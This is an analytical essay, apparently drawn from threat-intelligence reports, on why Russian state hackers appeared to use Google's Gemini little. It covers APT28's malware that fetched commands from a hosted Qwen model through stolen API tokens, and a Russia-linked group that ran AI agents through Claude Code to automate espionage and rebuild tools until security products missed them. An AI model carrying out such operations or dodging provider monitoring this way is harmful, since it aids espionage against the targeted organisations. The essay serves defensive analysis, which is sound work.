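The Russian hackers in the February 2024 announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI were Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT28. Microsoft links the group to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Microsoft tracked the group's infrastructure and shared what it saw with OpenAI so OpenAI could look for misuse of its models.

APT28 had asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. It also wanted help with basic scripting, such as manipulating files and running several processes at once. Microsoft thought the group was exploring what a new technology could do.

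Microsoft's profiles give slight support to the idea that Russian hackers favored Western models other than Gemini. They cover five groups: one Russian, one Iranian, one North Korean and two Chinese. Russia doesn't stand out as a light user among them, but Microsoft chose the groups to illustrate techniques and gave no figures on how much each used the models.

The secrecy explanation fits this case less well. Hackers from Russian military intelligence asked an American company's model about satellites and radar during a war, even though the questions alone revealed something about their goals.

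The announcement may have changed their behavior, however. Near the start of the year Google studied, it warned APT28 that American companies were watching for state hackers and would disable their accounts. A group that was careless in 2023 could have been careful for most of 2024. But the same announcement covered Iranian, Chinese and North Korean groups, whose accounts were also disabled, and hackers from those countries used Gemini heavily that year. The warning would explain low Russian use only if Russian hackers took it more seriously than the others did.

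### A Chinese model on an American platform

In June 2025, APT28 was using LLM-querying malware against Ukrainian targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. The malware was disguised as an image generator and collected documents and information about the victim's computer. It requested the commands for this from a model each time it ran, rather than containing them. GTIG had not previously seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

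The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. APT28 could have run it on its own server, but the malware reached it through Hugging Face, an American platform. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that Russian hackers wanted full control of their infrastructure. The use of a Chinese model doesn't fit a preference for Western models either.

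GTIG thought the malware probably used stolen API tokens, which let a program use someone else's account. To Hugging Face, the requests would have appeared to come from the tokens' real owners. Hackers who worry about monitoring can therefore keep using a Western platform through another customer's account. If Russian hackers had done something similar with Gemini in 2024, such as using stolen accounts, GTIG might well have missed them. This makes the missed-accounts explanation more believable, though GTIG has reported no such case involving Russian hackers and Gemini.

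APT28 may also have had an engineering reason for using Hugging Face. Qwen's 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, far too much to put on a victim's laptop unnoticed. The malware therefore had to use a model hosted elsewhere, and a popular public platform attracts less suspicion than an unknown server. A hacker who wants help writing code has none of these constraints, so the choice of model for PROMPTSTEAL is weak evidence of which chatbot APT28's programmers used themselves.

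### Russian groups in Google's later reports

In Google's next three reports, published in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, GTIG named at least ten Chinese, North Korean and Iranian hacking groups that had used Gemini, but no Russian one. If Russian use had been low only because 2024 was a quiet year, Russian hackers should have started to appear in these reports.

In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) included Russia among four countries whose hackers and propagandists had used AI in late 2025, but the only Russian activity it described in connection with Gemini was propaganda. GTIG selects its case studies, so a Russian hacking group could have used Gemini without being mentioned. Still, the gap that Google found in 2024 seems to have lasted.

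The same edition contains a case that could be Russian. A group that GTIG calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, then soon sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. GTIG did not attribute the group to any country. Russian intelligence is an obvious suspect, though many others also spy on Ukraine. Google can therefore catch a group misusing Gemini and connect the misuse to a real attack without being able to add it to any country's total.

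GREYVIBE used both ChatGPT and Gemini against Ukraine from August 2025. It is a "Russia-nexus" group, meaning that evidence such as language, targets and working hours points to Russia without proving state control. If the Russian state does direct GREYVIBE, the case counts against both secrecy and a preference for Gemini's competitors as explanations for low Russian use. If GREYVIBE is a criminal or volunteer group, it has different things to lose from exposure than Russia's intelligence services do, so its habits are poor evidence about theirs.

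SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Register, claimed more broadly that Russian cyber groups were "extensively using" tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and create lures. It did not name the groups, say whether the state controlled them, or explain who had observed them, so it is not enough to show that Russian state hackers had taken up Gemini.

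### Midnight Blizzard and Claude

The most detailed Russian case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic disrupted a group it calls GTG-20006, which had used Claude to automate much of its espionage.

Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard. At least one operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear, to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic's wording is cautious, so the SVR's involvement is likely but not certain.

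The hackers used AI at every stage, from researching targets and setting up phishing sites to running commands inside victims' networks and extracting and organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of their tools, AI agents modified and rebuilt the tool until the product no longer recognized it. The human operators mostly stepped in to refine the instructions that drove these workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They did this without Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, on which the company found no malicious hacking.

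Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defense companies. The hackers were particularly interested in drone technology. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days reverse engineering that system. They also broke into a North African government authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

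This case is the best evidence that Russian state hackers are willing to rely on a Western model other than Gemini, and that secrecy is not a fixed rule for them. By running so much of the operation through Claude, the hackers exposed their targets, tools and stolen data to an American company. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and published technical indicators that other defenders can use to look for the group. The hackers took this risk even though the point of staying off Western platforms is to avoid such exposure.

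The case is weaker as evidence that Russian hackers prefer Claude to Gemini. Anthropic can't see what the same people do on Google's service. Martin also pointed out that Anthropic did not publish overall figures on the misuse it detects. Without them, we can't tell whether Russian groups make up a larger share of the state hackers on Claude than on Gemini.

### Cases where the model is unknown

Other reports confirm that Russia-linked hackers use AI but give little evidence of which models they use. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that Russia-nexus hackers had used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contained large amounts of AI-written decoy code, whose only use to the attacker is to make the program look less suspicious. GTIG inferred the use of AI from the code itself, including comments in CANFAIL that identified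 blocks the program never used. GTIG did not name the model, and the hackers could have produced such code with ChatGPT, Gemini or a model on their own computers.

SecurityBrief reported another case from GTIG's September 2026 findings, in which a Russian group called UNC5792 had experimented with AI models in bots that monitored Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. SecurityBrief's description of the experiment doesn't identify the models. Prokopenkov (2026), in *From the Battlefield to Your Phone*, a talk by a Google researcher, described UNC5792 as part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and said it had taken over the Signal accounts of officials and military leaders on a mass scale.

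With UNC5792, the public cases include hackers linked to the GRU, the SVR and the FSB, Russia's three main intelligence services. Google explains the low use as if "Russian actors" had made one choice together. But the services could easily have had different rules about foreign software, and groups within one service might not all have followed its rules, so low use of Gemini may have had several causes.

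The website Anti Abuse, citing GTIG, described a less sophisticated group, possibly tied to Russian intelligence, that had begun using LLMs to make up for some of its weaknesses. The group mainly targeted Ukraine's defense, military, government and energy sectors. This suggests an explanation that Google did not list. Russia's stronger groups may have used Gemini little in 2024 because they had little need for it, since a chatbot that can explain malware is most useful to someone who has trouble reading it.

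The automated attack of November 2026 is a separate case because Google did not attribute it to a state. According to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of Politico's reporting, the attackers had used Russian in a configuration file and were particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A few lines of Russian may show which language someone works in but not who employs them, and many Russian speakers live outside Russia. Otto reported that the tools also favored speed over stealth and left obvious traces. No public evidence shows that Russian state hackers were behind the attack, but if they were, they had stopped worrying much about being noticed.

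### Why later cases are weak evidence about 2024

AI became much more useful to hackers between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, a hacker who risked using a Western chatbot might get some help with a script. By 2026, GTG-20006 could use Claude Code, which did not exist in 2024, to have agents do much of the work of a spying campaign. A group that cared equally about secrecy in both years could have avoided Western models in 2024 and adopted them in 2026 because the benefit had come to outweigh the risk of exposure. The Claude case therefore can't rule out secrecy as the reason for low use in 2024.

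The risks may also have changed, though the direction is less clear. Hackers learned more from each public report about how AI companies catch them, but stolen credentials and services that pool many users' accounts gave them new ways to hide. Either change could have affected where Russian hackers went for help.

A second problem is that the public cases come from places where Western investigators can look. OpenAI and Anthropic find hackers on their own services, but nobody has a comparable view of a model running on a computer in Moscow. Suppose that 12 Russian groups use AI, six through Western services and six through models they host themselves. If Western companies catch half of the groups on their services, the public record will contain three cases of Western models and none of self-hosting. The lack of a confirmed Russian case of self-hosting is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't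 happen. The Chinese group that ran a local model was discovered after it had put the model in its victims' cloud systems, and a more cautious group would keep the model on its own computers.

Malware recovered from victims is less affected by this bias, because investigators can study it whichever model the hackers used. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM would have contained the same telltale code if a self-hosted model had written it. But recovered malware seldom reveals which model was used. PROMPTSTEAL is an exception because it had to contact its model while it ran.

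APT28's use of OpenAI's models is the most relevant case for 2024, since it came just before or at the very start of the period Google studied. It makes a preference for other Western models somewhat more likely, at least for one group. A much better test would be OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of the Russian, Iranian, Chinese and North Korean groups using their services in 2024. If few Russian groups used those services either, secrecy, self-hosting or lack of interest would become more likely explanations. If Russian groups were common there, they were probably using Google's competitors instead of Gemini. Knowing which three Russian groups GTIG found using Gemini would also help, but GTIG did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether APT28 or Midnight Blizzard was among them.
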